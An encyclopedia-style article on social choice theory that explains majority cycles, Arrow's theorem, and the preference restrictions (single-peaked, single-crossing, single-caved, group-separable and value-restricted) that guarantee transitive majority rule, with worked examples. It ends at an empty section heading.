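# Single-peaked, single-crossing and value-restricted preferences

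## Majority cycles and what it means to restrict preferences

Single-peaked, single-crossing and value-restricted preferences are patterns in how the members of a group rank the same set of options. Any one of these patterns is enough to prevent cycles in majority voting. They are studied in social choice theory, which examines how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. The best-known result about them is a theorem on options arranged along a line, which the Scottish economist Duncan Black published in 1948. The French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet had observed in 1785 that the preferences of the majority can be inconsistent even when every voter's preferences are consistent.

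Three voters and three alternatives are enough to produce a majority cycle. Let abc denote the ranking that puts a first, b second and c third, and suppose the three voters' rankings are abc, bca and cab.

| Vote between | Voter 1 (abc) | Voter 2 (bca) | Voter 3 (cab) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | a | b | a | a wins 2–1 |
| b and c | b | b | c | b wins 2–1 |
| c and a | a | c | c | c wins 2–1 |

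In a Condorcet cycle, a majority prefers a to b, a majority prefers b to c, and a majority prefers c to a. Whichever alternative the group picks, a majority prefers another. Many committees vote on options two at a time and carry the winner forward. In a cycle, this lets whoever sets the agenda decide the outcome, because the alternative left out of the first vote always wins. If a meets b first, a wins and then loses to c. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), the economist Kenneth Arrow saw a real case in how recent Congresses had dealt with federal aid to education, where the alternatives were no aid, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and parochial schools.

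### Rankings, profiles and the majority relation

Let there be n voters and m alternatives. A ranking lists all the alternatives from best to worst without ties, so there are m! possible rankings, which is 6 for three alternatives and 120 for five. A profile lists one ranking for each voter. The cycle above comes from the profile (abc, bca, cab).

The majority relation puts a above b when more voters prefer a to b than b to a, and a and b tie if the numbers are equal. A Condorcet winner beats every other alternative in a pairwise majority vote, and a weak Condorcet winner beats or ties with every other. A relation is transitive if, whenever a is at least as good as b and b is at least as good as c, a is also at least as good as c. The majority relation need not be transitive, even though each voter's ranking is.

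Having a Condorcet winner is a weaker property than having a transitive majority relation. Adding a fourth alternative d at the top of each ranking in the cycle gives dabc, dbca and dcab. Then d beats every other alternative three votes to none, but a, b and c still form a majority cycle. This cycle matters only if the group needs a complete order, perhaps because d may turn out to be unavailable.

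With an even number of voters, a milder failure can occur. Suppose four voters have the rankings bac, bac, cba and cba. Alternatives a and c tie, two votes to two, and so do c and b. If the majority relation were transitive, a would be at least as good as b, yet all four voters prefer b to a. The relation is still quasi-transitive, meaning that its strict part (the outright wins) is transitive, while the ties need not be. This is usually good enough for choosing a winner, and here b and c are both weak Condorcet winners.

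### Arrow's theorem and the condition to give up

Condorcet's example concerns one voting method. Arrow asked whether any method at all can turn every profile into a sensible collective ranking. The modern version of his theorem, as it stands in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, uses five conditions:

- Universal (or unrestricted) domain: the method gives a result for every logically possible profile.
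- Ordering: the collective preference is complete, so that it compares every pair of alternatives, and transitive.
- Weak Pareto principle: if every voter prefers a to b, the group prefers a to b.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's preference between a and b depends only on how each voter compares a with b.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no voter whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever the others want.

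With three or more alternatives and at least two voters, no method satisfies all five.

Independence is the least obvious of these conditions, and Arrow illustrated it with a points system that clubs often use. Three voters rank four candidates, and a first place earns 4 points, a second 3, a third 2 and a last place 1. Two voters have the ranking xyzw and the third has zwxy, so x wins with 10 points to 8 for z. If y, whom every voter ranks below x, drops out and the remaining three candidates are scored in the same way, x and z tie. The group's choice between x and z has changed although no voter has changed how they rank the two.

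Unlike the points system, pairwise majority voting satisfies independence, because it counts only the votes on the pair in question. It also respects unanimity, has no dictator and works on any profile. It violates only ordering, and only on profiles like Condorcet's. If such profiles are excluded, majority voting satisfies every condition except the requirement to work on any profile.

The theory of restricted preferences relaxes universal domain, the demand that a method work for a wide range of individual rankings. Arrow himself pointed to this route. He was not willing to compare the strength of different people's preferences, and he kept his conditions on what makes a method satisfactory, so he concluded that universal domain was the only thing left to relax. Dropping independence means accepting a method with a known defect, whereas dropping universal domain keeps majority rule intact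 but relies on an empirical claim about what voters want, which may be false.

Not every assumption about voters' preferences avoids the impossibility. Arrow's original first condition already covered only "admissible" rankings, those that fit prior assumptions about how people form preferences, and he tried the standard assumptions of economics: people care only about their own share of goods, and they prefer more to less. Suppose that two people divide ten units each of two goods, and that the first person's share is (5, 1), (4, 2) or (3, 3), with the rest going to the second. Switching from any of these divisions to another gives each person more of one good and less of the other. The assumptions therefore allow both people to rank the three divisions in any of the six possible orders, and the impossibility still holds. To avoid it, a restriction has to limit how different people's rankings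 can disagree.

### Two senses of "restriction"

In their survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022) distinguish two meanings of "domain". In most of the economic literature, a domain is a set of rankings, and each voter may hold any ranking in the set, regardless of the other voters' rankings. In the survey, a domain is a set of profiles, so a restriction is a property of the whole list of voters' rankings.

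Single-peaked preferences illustrate the difference. An axis is an ordering of the alternatives along a line, such as a, b, c. A ranking is single-peaked on an axis if the voter has a favourite alternative and, on each side of it, prefers alternatives that are closer to it. On the axis a, b, c, only the two rankings that put b last, acb and cab, are not single-peaked. The other four (abc, bac, bca and cba) form a domain in the economists' sense, and we can check whether a voter's ranking belongs to it from that voter's ballot alone.

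In the second sense, a profile is single-peaked if there is some axis on which every voter's ranking is single-peaked. A profile with one voter whose ranking is acb now counts as single-peaked, since her ranking is single-peaked on the axis a, c, b. The same is true of each of the six rankings on its own. The three rankings of the Condorcet cycle are not all single-peaked on any one axis, which Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, leaves the reader to check axis by axis. A ranking of three alternatives is single-peaked on an axis unless it puts the middle alternative last. The three voters in the cycle put c, a and b last respectively, so whichever alternative is in the middle, one voter's ranking is not single-peaked.

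For cycles, it makes little difference which sense is used, because the majority relation depends only on the profile, so a theorem about one fixed axis covers every profile for which an axis exists. The choice matters more for other questions. If the axis is fixed and public, a voter who wants to misreport her preferences must still submit a ranking that fits it. If any axis is allowed, a false ballot might change the axis, as Elkind and colleagues point out, and it becomes less clear what an honest or dishonest ballot can achieve. Someone asking how many different rankings a cycle-free domain can contain usually has a set of rankings in mind, while someone studying the ballots from an election wants to know whether any axis fits them.

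Single-crossing, also known as order restriction, is a property of a preference profile. A profile is single-crossing if its voters can be ordered so that, for every pair of alternatives, support switches from one to the other at most once along the order. Only a combination of rankings can violate this condition.

Requiring only that a profile have a weak Condorcet winner is a fragile restriction, because removing a voter can leave the profile without one. In the profile (abc, abc, bca, cab), a beats b by three votes to one and ties with c, so a is a weak Condorcet winner. If one of the two abc voters drops out, the remaining three votes form a majority cycle. Single-peaked, single-crossing and value-restricted profiles all keep their structure when voters or alternatives drop out, a property that Elkind and colleagues call hereditary.

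### Why the number of voters is odd and the rankings strict

Many theorems in this field assume that the number of voters n is odd, because most of the proofs use the fact that any two groups that each contain more than half of the voters share a member. So if a majority prefers a to b and a majority prefers b to c, at least one voter ranks a over b over c. This argument can fail when there are ties, because two groups of exactly half the voters may have no member in common. In the profile (bac, bac, cba, cba), a ties with c and c ties with b, but no voter ranks a over c over b. Every voter prefers b to a, so transitivity fails.

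If n is odd and no voter's ranking contains ties, every pair of alternatives has an outright winner, so the difficulty cannot arise. If n is even, the results usually hold in a weaker form. A single-peaked or single-crossing profile still has at least one weak Condorcet winner and a quasi-transitive majority relation.

Having an odd number of voters does not help if voters may be indifferent. If a fifth voter who likes a, b and c equally joins the same four, the tallies do not change and transitivity still fails. Allowing ties also raises the number of possible rankings of three alternatives from 6 to 13, and the definitions need extra clauses, for example on whether a voter with two equally good favourites has one peak or two. Rankings here are therefore strict unless the text says otherwise.

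### How the main conditions fit together

Preferences are Euclidean on a line if every voter and every alternative has a position on the line and each voter prefers the nearer of any two alternatives. Amartya Sen introduced value restriction in 1966. Preferences are value-restricted if every triple of alternatives contains one that no voter ranks first among the three, one that no voter ranks second, or one that no voter ranks last.

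Euclidean preferences on a line are both single-peaked and single-crossing. They are single-peaked because each voter likes alternatives less the farther they are from the voter's position in either direction. They are single-crossing because voters to the left of the midpoint between two alternatives prefer the left one and voters to the right prefer the right one, so support switches once from left to right along the line.

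Single-peaked and single-crossing profiles are value-restricted. Elkind and colleagues prove that a profile is value-restricted exactly when it does not contain the Condorcet cycle, meaning that no three voters rank any three alternatives in the pattern abc, bca, cab. Single-peakedness and single-crossingness still hold when voters or alternatives are removed, so it is enough to show that the cycle alone satisfies neither. The check on the three axes already showed that it is not single-peaked. It is not single-crossing because each voter is alone on one pair: only the abc voter prefers a to c, only the bca voter prefers b to a, and only the cab voter prefers c to b. However the three voters are ordered, the middle one therefore disagrees with both neighbours on some pair, and the preference on that pair switches twice along the line.

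None of these inclusions holds in reverse, and single-peakedness and single-crossingness do not imply each other.

| Profile | Euclidean on a line | Single-peaked | Single-crossing | Value-restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abc, bac, bca, cba | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| bcdeaf, dcbeaf, dcefba | no | yes | yes | yes |
| abcd, abdc, bacd, badc | no | yes | no | yes |
| abc, cab, cba | no | no | yes | yes |
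| bac, bca, acb, cab | no | no | no | yes |
| abc, bca, cab | no | no | no | no |

The profile abcd, abdc, bacd, badc is single-peaked on the axis c, b, a, d, but it is not single-crossing. A single-crossing order would have to put the first voter next to the second and the third next to the fourth, because of how they rank a and b. It would also have to put the first next to the third and the second next to the fourth, because of how they rank c and d. No line of four voters meets all these conditions. The profile bac, bca, acb, cab is not single-crossing for the same reason, with the pairs a, b and a, c. It is not single-peaked either, because each of the three alternatives comes last for some voter, but it is value-restricted, because no voter ranks b in the middle.

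The profile with six alternatives is the subtlest of these. Its only axis, apart from the reverse, is a, b, c, d, e, f, and the voters are already in single-crossing order. Even so, no positions on a line can produce it, as Elkind and colleagues show with the following argument. Let the letters also stand for the positions of the alternatives. The first voter prefers e to a and b to c, so she must be to the right of (a+e)/2 and to the left of (b+c)/2. By the same reasoning, the second voter is between (c+d)/2 and (a+f)/2, and the third is between (b+f)/2 and (d+e)/2. Hence the three lower bounds must add up to less than the three upper bounds. But each set of bounds uses every letter once, so both sums equal (a+b+c+d+e+f)/2, a contradiction. Any example of this kind needs at least three voters, and one with three voters needs at least six alternatives.

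## Single-peaked preferences and the median voter theorem

Duncan Black rediscovered majority cycles in the 1940s and looked for a way to avoid them. According to *Black's Single-Peakedness Condition*, the answer came to him in a flash of insight. He published it in 1948 in a paper on the rationale of group decision-making.

Black's paper concerns a committee whose members can each rank all of the several motions before it. The committee votes on every pair of motions and adopts the one, if there is one, that wins a simple majority against each of the others. Vlek (2009), in *Duncan Black*, points out that Black thought it reasonable to assume that members vote as they really feel, so he was not yet concerned with manipulation.

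Black drew each committee member's preferences as a graph, with the motions along the horizontal axis and a higher point for a motion the member likes better. In some important practical problems, such as choosing a numerical quantity like the school-leaving age, he expected these points to lie on a curve with a single peak. A member who thinks 15 is the right age will probably like 16 less, and 17 less still.

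Kenneth Arrow arrived at the same restriction independently and published it in 1951. He stated it without curves, as a condition on three alternatives at a time.

### Three equivalent definitions

Fix an axis and take one voter's ranking. The ranking is single-peaked on the axis if it meets any one of these conditions, because each of them implies the others:

- Falling preference (Black's version): if b lies between the voter's favourite and a, the voter prefers b to a.
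- No valley (essentially Arrow's version): of any three alternatives, the one in the middle on the axis is not the voter's least preferred.
- Intervals: for every number k, the voter's k best alternatives form an unbroken stretch of the axis.

Suppose that preference falls on each side of the favourite, and let x, y and z lie in that order from left to right. If the favourite is to the left of y, then y lies between the favourite and z, so the voter prefers y to z. If the favourite is to the right of y, the voter prefers y to x for the same reason. If y is the favourite, the voter prefers it to both. So y is never the worst of the three, and there is no valley.

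Now suppose there are no valleys. If the voter's k best alternatives had a gap, some alternative outside the set would lie between two members, and the voter would like it less than either. That would be a valley, so the k best alternatives form an interval.

Finally, suppose all these top sets are intervals, and let b lie between the favourite and a. The set of alternatives the voter likes at least as much as a contains both a and the favourite, so it also contains b. The voter therefore prefers b to a, which is Black's condition again.

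Checking for valleys requires looking only at triples of consecutive alternatives on the axis, which with five alternatives means three triples instead of ten. In the interval version, a voter's top m − 1 alternatives must form an unbroken stretch of the axis, so the voter's last choice is always at one end. A profile in which three different alternatives come last is therefore not single-peaked on any axis.

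As an example, suppose that five council members are choosing among five tax rates.

| Member | Ranking of the rates, best to worst | Peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 20%, 30%, 40%, 50%, 10% | 20% |
| 3 | 30%, 20%, 10%, 40%, 50% | 30% |
| 4 | 40%, 50%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 40% |
| 5 | 40%, 30%, 50%, 20%, 10% | 40% |

All five rankings are single-peaked on the natural axis from 10% to 50%. For example, member 5's best two rates are 30% and 40%, her best three run from 30% to 50%, and her best four run from 20% to 50%. A ranking with 20% first and 50% second would not be single-peaked, because 30% and 40% lie between those rates but would rank below both. Single-peakedness does not determine how a voter compares rates on opposite sides of the peak. Members 4 and 5 both have their peak at 40%, but member 4 prefers 50% to 30% and member 5 prefers the reverse.

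### Why the median peak wins

If n is odd, the median voter is the one in position (n+1)/2 when the voters are ordered by their peaks along the axis. By Black's theorem, now usually called the median voter theorem, that voter's peak beats every other alternative in a pairwise majority vote.

To prove this, call the median peak c and take any rival a to its left. The median voter and everyone after her in the line have their peaks at c or to its right. For each of them, c is either the favourite or lies between a and the favourite, so they all prefer c to a. There are (n+1)/2 of them, which is a majority. If the rival is to the right of c, the same argument applies to the median voter and everyone before her.

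The council members' peaks, in order, are 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 40%, so the median is 30%. It beats 10% and 50% by four votes to one, and 20% and 40% by three votes to two. The proof depends only on the order of the peaks and, as Vlek notes, not on the shape of the curves. If members 4 and 5 wanted 50% instead, the council would still choose 30%.

With an even number of voters there are two middle voters, and every alternative from one middle peak to the other is a weak Condorcet winner. Elkind and colleagues give an example with six voters whose peaks are a, a, b, d, d and e on the axis a, b, c, d, e. The middle peaks are b and d, so b, c and d all win or tie against every rival, although c is nobody's favourite. Black let the chair's casting vote break a tie between the two middle peaks.

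### From a winner to a full ranking

For odd n, single-peakedness also makes the whole majority relation transitive. Suppose three alternatives form a cycle, and let y be the one between the other two on the axis. One of the others, x, beats y, and the third, z, beats x. Since two strict majorities always share at least one voter, some voter prefers z to x and x to y. This voter ranks the middle alternative last of the three, which contradicts single-peakedness, so the cycle cannot exist. With odd n and strict rankings, no pair can tie, and a relation without ties or three-way cycles is transitive.

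Another proof also gives a method for finding the ranking. Deleting an alternative from a single-peaked profile leaves a single-peaked profile. We can therefore take the median peak, delete it, take the median peak of what remains, and so on. In the tax example, 30% comes first. Without it the peaks are 10%, 20%, 20%, 40% and 40%, so 20% comes second. Repeating the step gives 40%, then 50%, then 10%.

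None of the five council members holds this ranking. Member 3 is the median voter in the first round, but she prefers 10% to 40%, while a majority prefers 40% to 10%. The smallest examples of this kind have three voters. Elkind and colleagues use the rankings abcd, bcda and cbad, which are single-peaked on the axis a, b, c, d. The majority ranking is bcad, which none of the three voters holds. The voter with ranking bcda is the median when all four alternatives are available, but when only a and d remain she prefers d, and the other two outvote her. In a single-crossing profile with an odd number of voters, by contrast, at least one voter always holds the majority ranking.

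If the number of voters is odd, the majority ranking of a single-peaked profile is itself single-peaked on the same axis. More than half of the voters have their peak at the Condorcet winner or to its left. If a and b both lie to the right of the winner, with b closer to it, all of these voters prefer b to a. The same argument applies to alternatives on the left, with the sides reversed.

Transitivity can fail when n is even. It fails for the previous section's profile bac, bac, cba, cba, which is single-peaked on the axis a, b, c.

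### How much one axis rules out

For a given axis with m alternatives, 2^(m−1) rankings are single-peaked. We can build each one from the bottom up. The last place must go to one of the two ends of the axis, the next-to-last place to one of the two ends of what remains, and so on. This gives two options at each of m − 1 steps, after which one alternative remains for the top.

With five alternatives, single-peakedness on a given scale allows 16 of the 120 possible rankings. Feld and Grofman calculate in *Partial single peakedness* that the share falls from 67% with three alternatives to 33% with four, 4% with six and 1% with seven. They call single-peakedness an extremely strong condition and think that there are practically no political situations in which everybody's preferences meet it over all the alternatives. But these shares do not estimate how often the assumption fails, because voters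 who think in terms of one scale do not pick their rankings at random.

A ranking of m alternatives is single-peaked on 2^(m−1) axes, which is also the number of rankings that are single-peaked on a given axis. To construct these axes, we place the favourite first and then add the other alternatives in order of preference, each at either the left or the right end. If two voters have exactly opposite rankings, the only axes on which both are single-peaked are the two rankings themselves.

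Other sets of rankings also prevent cycles, and some of them are larger. With four alternatives the largest contains nine rankings, whereas an axis allows eight. Puppe (2016), in *The Single-Peaked Domain Revisited*, asks what sets the single-peaked rankings apart from these alternatives. He looks at Condorcet domains, which are sets of strict rankings from which no odd number of voters can produce a majority cycle, and considers three properties that such a set may have:

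- Minimal richness: every alternative comes first in at least one ranking.
- Connectedness: one can get from any ranking in the set to any other by swapping two neighbouring alternatives at a time, without leaving the set.
- Maximal width: the set contains some ranking together with its exact reverse.

The set of all rankings that fit an axis has all three properties. Puppe proves the converse, that every Condorcet domain with these properties is single-peaked. If adding any other ranking to such a domain would allow a majority cycle, the domain consists of exactly the 2^(m−1) rankings that fit one axis.

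Each property is necessary for the result. Take the eight rankings of a, b, c and d that put both a and b above both c and d, or both c and d above both a and b. They cannot produce a cycle, they include abcd and dcba, and every alternative comes first in two of them. But every alternative also comes last in two of them, so they are not single-peaked on any axis. They are not connected, because any path of single swaps from the rankings with a and b on top to those with c and d on top passes through a ranking such as acbd, which mixes the two pairs. The domain with nine rankings is connected and has maximal width, so it must lack minimal richness, meaning that some alternative never comes first in it.

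Puppe describes his result as a conditional defence of single-peakedness. Anyone who wants majority voting to be consistent for every possible odd electorate, and who finds the three properties natural, has to accept single-peaked preferences. He adds that if single-peakedness is doubtful in some setting, so is the guarantee of consistent majorities. But the guarantee covers every combination of rankings from the domain, and a particular electorate may avoid cycles without it.

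### Voting rules that reward honesty

Black assumed that voters are honest, but a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting her preferences. Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) proved that if voters may hold any ranking and at least three alternatives can win, the only strategyproof rules are dictatorships, in which one fixed voter always gets her favourite. If preferences are single-peaked, some strategyproof rules are not dictatorships.

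Under the median rule, each voter reports a peak on an axis that everyone knows, and the rule selects the median of the reports. Suppose a voter's true peak is to the left of the median. If she reports another point to the left, the outcome doesn't change. If she reports a point to the right of the median, the outcome either stays the same or moves right, further from her peak. By the same argument, a voter on the right can't gain by misreporting, and the median voter already gets her favourite outcome.

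Averaging the peaks does not have this property. Suppose the council may now adopt any rate from 0% to 100%. The average of the five peaks is 28%. If the others report honestly, member 3, who wants 30%, can raise the average to 30% by reporting 40%. Member 5 can likewise get the 40% she wants by reporting 100%, whereas under the median rule that report would have left the outcome at 30%. Under averaging, every voter whose peak differs from the average has a reason to exaggerate.

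The median rule belongs to a large family of strategyproof rules, and in 1980 Hervé Moulin described all those that are anonymous and Pareto-optimal. A rule is anonymous if it does not matter who cast which ballot, and Pareto-optimal if it never selects an alternative when every voter prefers the same other alternative. On a fixed axis, an anonymous and Pareto-optimal rule is strategyproof if and only if there are n − 1 fixed alternatives, often called phantom voters, such that the outcome is always the median of these and the n reported peaks. The peaks and phantom voters make 2n − 1 values, which is an odd number, so the median is well defined even when n is even.

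The five council members need four phantoms. Where the phantoms stand determines the outcome.

| Phantoms | All nine values in order | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 10, 10, **10**, 20, 30, 40, 40 | 10%, the lowest peak |
| 10, 10, 50, 50 | 10, 10, 10, 20, **30**, 40, 40, 50, 50 | 30%, the median peak |
| 20, 20, 20, 20 | 10, 20, 20, 20, **20**, 20, 30, 40, 40 | 20% |
| 50, 50, 50, 50 | 10, 20, 30, 40, **40**, 50, 50, 50, 50 | 40%, the highest peak |

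With all four phantoms at 20%, that rate works like a status quo that only a unanimous council can change. If all five peaks lie on the same side of 20%, the outcome is the peak closest to 20%. Otherwise, the outcome is 20%.

These rules are strategyproof because the phantoms don't depend on anyone's report, so the argument for the ordinary median still applies. The harder half of Moulin's theorem is that no other rule qualifies. Elkind and colleagues present the economist William Thomson's interpretation of this result. Consider the profiles in which some voters report the left end of the axis and all the others report the right end. With five voters there are four such splits, with one to four voters choosing the right end. The designer of the rule can pick an outcome for each split, as long as more votes for the right never move the outcome left. These four outcomes are the phantoms, and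 they determine the outcome for every other profile.

Moulin's rules also resist manipulation by groups of voters acting together. On a scale from 0 to 1, placing the phantoms at 1/n, 2/n, ..., (n − 1)/n gives a strategyproof rule that approximates the average peak. The approximation can be loose in a small group. For the council, the phantoms are at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the rule selects 40%, although the average is 28%.

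### Single-caved preferences

Preferences are single-caved, or single-dipped, when each voter has a least preferred option and likes options more the further they are from it in either direction. For example, voters have such preferences when towns along a river must decide which of them will host a polluting plant and everyone wants it as far from home as possible. A profile is single-caved exactly when reversing every ranking makes it single-peaked.

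Reversing every ranking also reverses every majority, so with an odd number of voters the majority relation is still transitive. The winner is always at one end of the river, because every voter's favourite is one of the two end sites and more than half of them must share the same favourite.

Far fewer strategyproof rules exist for single-caved preferences than for single-peaked ones. Elkind and colleagues report that such a rule can have at most two possible outcomes, which are the two ends of the axis if the rule must follow a unanimous first choice. A designer cannot use phantom voters to make a middle site a possible outcome, even if few people live near it. In a counterpart to Puppe's theorem, any connected Condorcet domain that has maximal width, and in which every alternative comes last in some ranking, is single-caved.

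### Black's theorem and competition between parties

Black believed that his theorem could grow into a general theory of politics, much as Adam Smith's ideas had grown into a theory of markets. Aldrich writes in *Duncan Black* that Black did not complete this work. The best-known political claim connected with the theorem is that competing parties converge on the median voter's position. It comes from Anthony Downs, who in 1957 adapted a model of competing firms that Harold Hotelling had devised in 1929.

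Downs's argument uses Black's theorem as one step. Two candidates each choose a position on a line, and voters support the closer one. If one candidate takes any position other than the median voter's, the other can win by moving to the median, so both end up there. Unlike Black's theorem, this argument assumes that the candidates care only about winning, that they can take any position freely, and that no third candidate will enter.

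Evidence on politicians' behaviour bears on these extra assumptions. In 1996 Steven Levitt compared US senators from the same state who belonged to different parties. Downs's model predicts that they will vote alike because they answer to the same voters, but their records were only slightly more similar than those of random pairs of senators. In 2004 David Lee, Enrico Moretti and Matthew Butler found that gaining or losing supporters in a district did not shift its candidates' positions. These findings count against convergence, but they do not conflict with Black's theorem, which concerns votes on a given set of options and does not depend on who proposes them or why.

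The theorem also does not extend to elections that do not compare the options in pairs. If the five council members each voted for their favourite rate and the rate with the most votes won, they would adopt 40% with two votes, even though the median rate, with one vote, would beat 40% in a direct vote.

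## Value restriction and the conditions for transitive majority rule

Black's theorem assumes one axis for all the alternatives, but the proof that majorities cannot cycle uses only one consequence of that assumption, which is that among any three alternatives there is one that nobody ranks last. Sen's *A Possibility Theorem on Majority Decisions* (1966) showed that a much weaker condition on triples is enough. Sen's condition covers single-peaked and single-caved preferences, Ken-ichi Inada's condition that the alternatives separate into two groups, and Ward's condition excluding "Latin squares", patterns like the Condorcet cycle in which each alternative takes each position once.

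### Sen's theorem

A never condition requires that a given member of a triple never take a given position among the three, for example that b never comes last. Each triple has nine possible never conditions. A profile is value-restricted if every triple satisfies at least one of them, which may differ from triple to triple. Sen's theorem for strict rankings is that a value-restricted profile with an odd number of voters has a transitive majority relation.

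To prove it, suppose the majority relation is not transitive. Since no pair can tie, there are three alternatives such that a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. Because any two majorities share a voter, some voter prefers a to b and b to c, so her ranking is abc. In the same way, some voter has the ranking bca and another has cab. Between them, these three rankings place each alternative first, second and third, so the triple satisfies none of the nine never conditions.

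When n is even, the same argument shows that the majority relation is quasi-transitive. A strict majority and a group of exactly half the voters always share a member, so if a beats b and b beats c, then c can tie with or beat a only if the same three rankings occur.

Conversely, a profile that does not contain a Condorcet cycle on any triple is value-restricted. *A simple proof of Sen's possibility theorem on majority decisions* (Elsholtz and List, 2005) makes this easy to see by sorting the six rankings of a triple into two families, {abc, bca, cab} and {acb, cba, bac}, which are Condorcet cycles in opposite directions. Each never condition excludes exactly one ranking from each family.

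| | acb does not occur | cba does not occur | bac does not occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc does not occur | a never first | b never middle | c never last |
| bca does not occur | c never middle | a never last | b never first |
| cab does not occur | b never last | c never first | a never middle |

Each of the nine never conditions appears in one of the nine cells, so a triple satisfies some never condition exactly when at least one ranking from each family is absent. A value-restricted set therefore contains at most four of the six rankings of any triple.

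### Single-peaked, single-caved and group-separable preferences

In every triple, the alternative that lies between the other two on the axis never comes last if preferences are single-peaked and never comes first if they are single-caved. Inada's group-separable preferences satisfy a never-middle condition on every triple. A profile is group-separable if every set of two or more alternatives can be split into two groups such that each voter ranks all of one group above all of the other, though voters may disagree about which group is better.

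Elkind and colleagues illustrate this with voters who rank six cities. The voters first compare continents, and some prefer Europe while others prefer North America. Within North America they compare Austin with Calgary. Within Europe they first compare Bergen with the south, then Nice with the Iberian cities, and finally Madrid with Lisbon. Among any three alternatives in such a profile, there is one that every voter ranks either above both of the others or below both, so it never comes in the middle. A candidate whom every voter either admires or detests creates the same pattern in a triple.

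With an odd number of voters, group-separable preferences also make the majority ranking easy to find. Each voter ranks all the cities on one continent above all those on the other, so every city on the continent that most voters prefer beats every city on the other. The same step then orders the groups within each continent, and so on down to single cities. Elkind and colleagues state that the majority relation of a group-separable profile is transitive without limiting the claim to odd electorates, but their own four-voter example contradicts it. In that example, Nice ties with Austin and Austin ties with Lisbon, yet Nice beats Lisbon three to one.

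Value restriction is weaker than all three of these conditions, even when every triple satisfies the same kind of never condition. For example, two voters with rankings abcd and dbca put at most two alternatives of any triple last, so every triple has an alternative that is never last. That alternative could be the middle of its triple, but no single axis works for every triple. Alternatives a and d must be at the ends because each is someone's last choice, and the ranking abcd then requires the axis a, b, c, d. On that axis, the second voter likes c less than both of its neighbours. Similarly, the rankings abcd and cadb satisfy a never-middle condition on every triple without being group-separable.

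Sen's condition lets different triples follow different patterns, which is why the largest cycle-free sets of rankings can contain more rankings than a single axis allows. However, Elkind and colleagues point out that a value-restricted profile may have too little structure for other purposes, such as quickly computing the results of complicated voting rules.

### When voters may be indifferent

Sen's original theorem allows voters to be indifferent between alternatives. Under the never conditions, a voter who likes a and b equally, and both more than c, counts as ranking each of a and b both first and second. A voter is concerned with a triple if she is not indifferent among all three of its members, and Sen requires an odd number of concerned voters for every triple. If a wholly indifferent fifth voter joins the profile bac, bac, cba, cba, only four of the five voters are concerned, so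 adding her does not restore transitivity.

Elsholtz and List instead require that, for every pair of alternatives, an odd number of voters are not indifferent between the two. This is easier to check and rules out ties. Neither requirement implies the other. Suppose that three voters each have a different favourite among a, b and c and are indifferent between the other two. All three are concerned, so Sen's requirement holds, but only two voters have a preference on each pair, so Elsholtz and List's requirement fails.

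In 1969 Sen and Prasanta Pattanaik added two further conditions:

- Extremal restriction: if some voter has the ranking xyz on a triple, every voter who prefers z to x has exactly the opposite ranking, zyx.
- Limited agreement: every triple contains two alternatives, x and y, such that every voter likes x at least as much as y.

When all rankings are strict, limited agreement implies value restriction, because if every voter prefers a to b, then no voter ranks b first. With ties, limited agreement can hold where value restriction fails. For instance, if some voters are indifferent between a and b and prefer both to c, then b is tied for first in their rankings.

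When rankings are strict, extremal restriction allows at most two of the six rankings of a triple, and these two must either be exact opposites, such as abc and cba, or differ by a swap of adjacent alternatives, such as abc and acb. The condition is less demanding when voters can be indifferent. For instance, preferences are dichotomous if each voter divides the alternatives into a better and a worse class and is indifferent within each. Extremal restriction then always holds, because no voter strictly ranks three alternatives.

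The three conditions secure different things.

| Condition holding on every triple | Any number of voters | Odd number of concerned voters on every triple |
|---|---|---|
| Extremal restriction | transitive | transitive |
| Value restriction | quasi-transitive | transitive |
| Limited agreement | quasi-transitive | transitive |

Quasi-transitivity is enough for choosing a winner. If we start with any alternative and keep moving to one that beats it, we never return to an earlier one, because the "beats" relation is transitive. With finitely many alternatives, we must therefore stop at one that nothing beats. Jain notes in *Domain Conditions and Social Rationality* that an even weaker property, acyclicity, also suffices. It requires only that in a chain where each alternative beats the next, the last never beats the first. But unlike transitivity and quasi-transitivity, acyclicity can hold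 on every triple and still fail on the whole set, so conditions on triples are a natural tool only for the two stronger properties.

Weddepohl (1970), in *Vector representation of majority voting*, gives a geometric explanation of why some of these conditions work for any number of voters and others do not. Three numbers represent a voter's preferences over a triple, one each for a against b, b against c and c against a. Each number is 1 if the voter prefers the first alternative of the pair, −1 if she prefers the second and 0 if she is indifferent, so abc becomes (1, 1, −1). Summing these numbers across voters gives the majority margins. The majority relation is intransitive exactly when at least one margin is non-zero and all the non-zero margins have the same sign. In a Condorcet cycle, all three are positive or all three are negative.

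For a dichotomous voter, the three numbers add up to zero. For example, a voter who likes a best and is indifferent between b and c has (1, 0, −1). The margins therefore also add up to zero, so they cannot all be positive or all be negative, whatever the number of voters.

Now suppose that every concerned voter ranks a strictly above or strictly below both other alternatives. Then a has the same margin over b as over c. If this margin is not zero, a beats both or loses to both, and the majority relation is transitive. If it is zero, a ties with both, and transitivity fails unless b and c also tie. The margin is zero only when equally many voters put a at the top and at the bottom, which is impossible when the number of concerned voters is odd. Weddepohl shows that a slightly weaker condition is enough: the rankings cannot be split into two groups held by equal numbers of concerned voters.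 For example, six voters satisfy this condition if five have one ranking and the sixth has another.

All of these conditions let every voter choose from the same set of rankings. Barberà and Ehlers (2007), in *Free Triples, Large Indifference Classes and the Majority Rule*, study cases in which the set differs from voter to voter. In their simplest example, the voters are also the candidates and stand in a line. Each voter distinguishes only three outcomes (her own election, that of someone to her left and that of someone to her right) and may rank these in any order. For any three candidates, every voter except the middle candidate is indifferent between at least two of them. The majority relation is always quasi-transitive in this situation.

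### What "necessary" means

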